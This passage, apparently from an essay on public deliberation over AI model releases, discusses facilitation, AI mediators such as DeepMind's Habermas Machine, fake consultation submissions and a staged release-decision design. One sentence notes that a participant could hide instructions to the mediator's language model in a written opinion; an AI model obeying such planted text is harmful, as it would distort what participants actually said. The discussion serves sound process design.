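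A private conversation lets people change their behaviour without losing face. It can also reveal a problem the facilitator can solve, such as that the person can't hear properly or thinks the briefing left something out. But nobody else can check what the facilitator said, and a dissenter might reasonably feel pressured to keep quiet. Assemblies could give members someone independent to complain to, as the IETF does through its appeals process.

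Expelling members can skew an assembly's make-up as well as hurt the people expelled. If the organisers expel three people and all three oppose AI, the assembly becomes more favourable to AI than the lottery made it. Organisers should decide in advance who can expel a member and on what grounds, and afterwards publish how many were expelled. Much of this advice comes from facilitators' experience rather than controlled comparisons, but it is consistent with the lack of domination in Deliberative Polls, which have trained moderators.

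Felps's experiment also includes an example of good facilitation, although nobody had appointed a facilitator. In the one group that Nick failed to harm, the diplomat's son never confronted him. According to Felps's account, as reported by Daniel Coyle, when Nick was hostile the student leaned in, smiled and eased the tension. He then asked the others a simple question, listened closely to the answers and drew more people in. The group kept talking about its task, and even Nick found himself being helpful despite his instructions.

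This is only one group, and it might have done well without him. But his method fits the model by Felps and colleagues, in which most of the harm comes from how teammates react. He may have stopped the damage early by giving them something else to react to. A chair could do the same by asking someone quiet a question about the task whenever a speaker becomes hostile. This would work less well with a person who won't stop talking, because the chair would have to interrupt them first.

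### Can software run the discussion?

Good facilitators are expensive, and an exercise with thousands of participants needs hundreds of them. Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which Meta used for its Community Forums, replaces facilitators with software. Participants meet by video in groups of about ten and queue to speak, and the platform ends each turn after a set time. It also prompts people who have been silent, flags abusive language and lets the group vote to move on.

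In 2024, Lodewijk Gelauff and colleagues at Stanford measured the effect of the platform's prompts. A prompt after a long silence made people 65% more likely to ask to speak in the next 30 seconds. For example, if 20 of 100 silent people would have asked anyway, about 33 would ask after a prompt. A language model rated what they then said about as highly as other contributions. The team has also reported that participants rate the platform about as highly as a human moderator. However, Stanford both developed and studied the platform, and these results don't show that groups reached better conclusions. A speaking queue is probably very effective against people who interrupt or talk too long, but it can't detect when someone uses their turns to repeat the same point.

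Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does more of a mediator's job. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in October 2024. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
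3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from these predictions.
4. Members write criticisms of the winning draft.
5. The program uses the criticisms to write new drafts and picks a winner in the same way.

Participants preferred the program's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. But the human mediators were participants assigned to the role by the researchers, so the study doesn't show that the program would beat a professional. The study measured which statements people liked and how far they agreed. The program does not check facts, so a group can agree more and still be wrong about whether a safeguard works.

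A disruptive participant can do little harm in this system because participants don't talk to one another. For the same reason, they can't question one another or hear how a risk would affect someone's life. One person could still try to manipulate the program by hiding instructions to the language model in a written opinion, which is called prompt injection.

Later research gives reasons for caution. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch published a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation than a human-facilitated one, and expected it to be of lower quality. They were imagining the process and might like it more after trying it. The display that Fulay and colleagues tested, described earlier, increased trust among those who used it. DeliberationBank, a dataset released in 2025, tested how well 18 language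 models summarised people's opinions, using judgements from 4,500 participants. The models tended to under-represent minority positions, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding out what worries people.

Whoever operates an AI mediator can change its instructions, and participants would struggle to notice. A developer shouldn't use its own model to summarise a debate about whether to release that model. An organiser could reduce the danger by choosing an AI mediator from a company with no stake in the decision, publishing the mediator's instructions and all the drafts it rejected, and asking a human facilitator to compare its summary with what people wrote.

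### Keeping false submissions out of open consultations

An organiser who accepts written comments from anyone has to deal with a different kind of disruption, since one person can pose as thousands. There are three main defences, and each lets something through:

| Defence | What it stops | What gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking identities | One person using many accounts | Real people whom a campaign has recruited or paid | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without the right documents |
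| Inviting people by lottery | Anyone who volunteers, under one name or many | False claims by people who were invited | People with useful evidence can't come forward |
| Judging content and ignoring numbers | Mass repetition of the same argument | Invented evidence and floods of different arguments | Staff time, and more power for whoever does the judging |

Identity checks vary in strength. Many of the fake comments on net neutrality used the names of real people, so checking names against a public register would not have caught them. To catch such fakes, the organiser has to ask the supposed senders whether they sent the comment, as the Los Angeles air regulator did with a small sample. Asking for a passport is more reliable but frightens off some of the people an organiser most wants to hear from, such as an employee who knows that a developer ignored a failed safety test.

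An independent body can partly solve this by checking each person's identity and giving them a single-use code. The organiser then knows that each submission comes from a different person, but not who they are. The independent body still has a list of names that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

A lottery mostly prevents one person from gaining influence through multiple accounts, because extra accounts don't bring more invitations. Organisers can select an assembly entirely by lottery, but they should also accept evidence from people who weren't selected, because a lottery would almost certainly miss an employee who has evidence of a failed test.

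The IETF deals with recruited supporters by judging the content of comments instead of counting them. If a hundred people make the same argument, the organiser records and answers it once, so repeating it gains nothing. This approach also requires no personal data, but it can take a lot of work. At a minute each, one person would need about 180 years of full-time work to read the 22 million comments on net neutrality. Software can group identical comments, but AI can now make each one different, and a thousand plausible claims about laboratory accidents would take far longer to check than to write. Ignoring numbers also discards information. If 50,000 real people say that a risk frightens them, that matters to a decision about what the public will accept, even if they add no new argument.

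Organisers can use written submissions to gather arguments and evidence, which they should judge by content. If they want to know how many people hold a view, a random sample will give a better answer than counting submissions.

### A design for one release decision

Suppose an independent public office has to decide whether a developer may release the model from the workshop. It could divide the decision into four stages, with different rules about who takes part in each.

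Organisers can start by inviting written submissions from anyone for six weeks. A nurse, for example, could submit figures on hospital capacity without spending two days at a workshop. Staff then combine the submissions into a public list of distinct issues, so a complaint that one person sends 500 times appears only once. Every issue on the list needs a written answer before the process ends.

The staff member who writes the list of issues could weaken the process by merging a sharp objection into a vague one that is easier to answer. People who sent submissions should therefore be able to see where the list covers their points and complain if it leaves an issue out, much as IETF participants can speak up when a chair misunderstands an objection.

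Next, a citizens' assembly decides how much risk is acceptable. Its 100 members hear from people who expect to benefit from the model and people who fear it. Each member then chooses how heavily to weigh harm against benefit, and the office takes the median, so nobody gains by exaggerating. With the figures used earlier, a median of 3 would mean the model may be released only if the chance of a serious incident is below about 0.67%.

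Members also have to decide how sure they want the specialists to be. Suppose ten specialists estimate the chance at 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.6%, 1% and 2.5%. Release passes if the assembly has chosen to use the median, which is 0.5%, but narrowly fails if it has chosen the mean, which is 0.69%. If the assembly has instead required a certain number of estimates to be below the limit, release passes when that number is eight and fails when it is nine. An office that chose among these rules after seeing the estimates could get whichever answer it wanted.

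The assembly's weak point is the information its members receive. Most people find it hard to say whether a 1 in 150 chance of a harm they have never experienced is acceptable, and small changes in the briefing could change their answer. Running two assemblies with separately written briefings would show how much this matters. If one chose a weight of 3 and the other 10, the office would know that it had not found a stable public view. The selection of members may also fail to be random. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly dropped seven members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

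Meanwhile, about twenty selected specialists, including the virologist, meet behind closed doors to examine the model's answers and estimate the risk. The office publishes its selection criteria, each participant's employer and the number of applicants it rejected, and reserves a few places for people from outside AI safety. The chair uses rough consensus to settle how to score the tests, and an independent group repeats the most important tests. Participants then write down their estimates separately. They should do this before the assembly announces its limit, because someone who knows that the limit is 0.67% may be tempted to report 0.6%.

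The stage where specialists estimate the risk of a serious incident is weak because nobody has much practice at it. Serious incidents are rare, so there are few past cases to check a specialist's judgement against, and twenty people who have read the same papers may all make the same mistake. Outsiders also can't inspect the evidence if it would help someone build a weapon. A second small team with the same access could at least show whether different specialists reach similar estimates.

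Finally, the office publishes its decision with its reasons, the range of estimates and an answer to every issue on the list. Anyone may appeal within 14 days, but only on the grounds that the office left an issue unanswered, broke its published criteria or lacked important new evidence. A reviewer who took no part in the earlier stages groups similar appeals and rules on them within another 30 days.

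The limits on grounds and time exist because people can use appeals to disrupt the work. The developer can't release the model during an appeal, since a successful appeal would achieve little once people had downloaded it. One determined person could therefore delay a harmless model by up to 44 days. A shorter time limit would reduce this delay but give a volunteer with a job less time to find a real mistake.

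The last stage also depends on the office having legal power over the release, which the White House accord and the developers' September pledges don't provide. Until a law does, a developer could take part in all four stages, lose, and release the model anyway.
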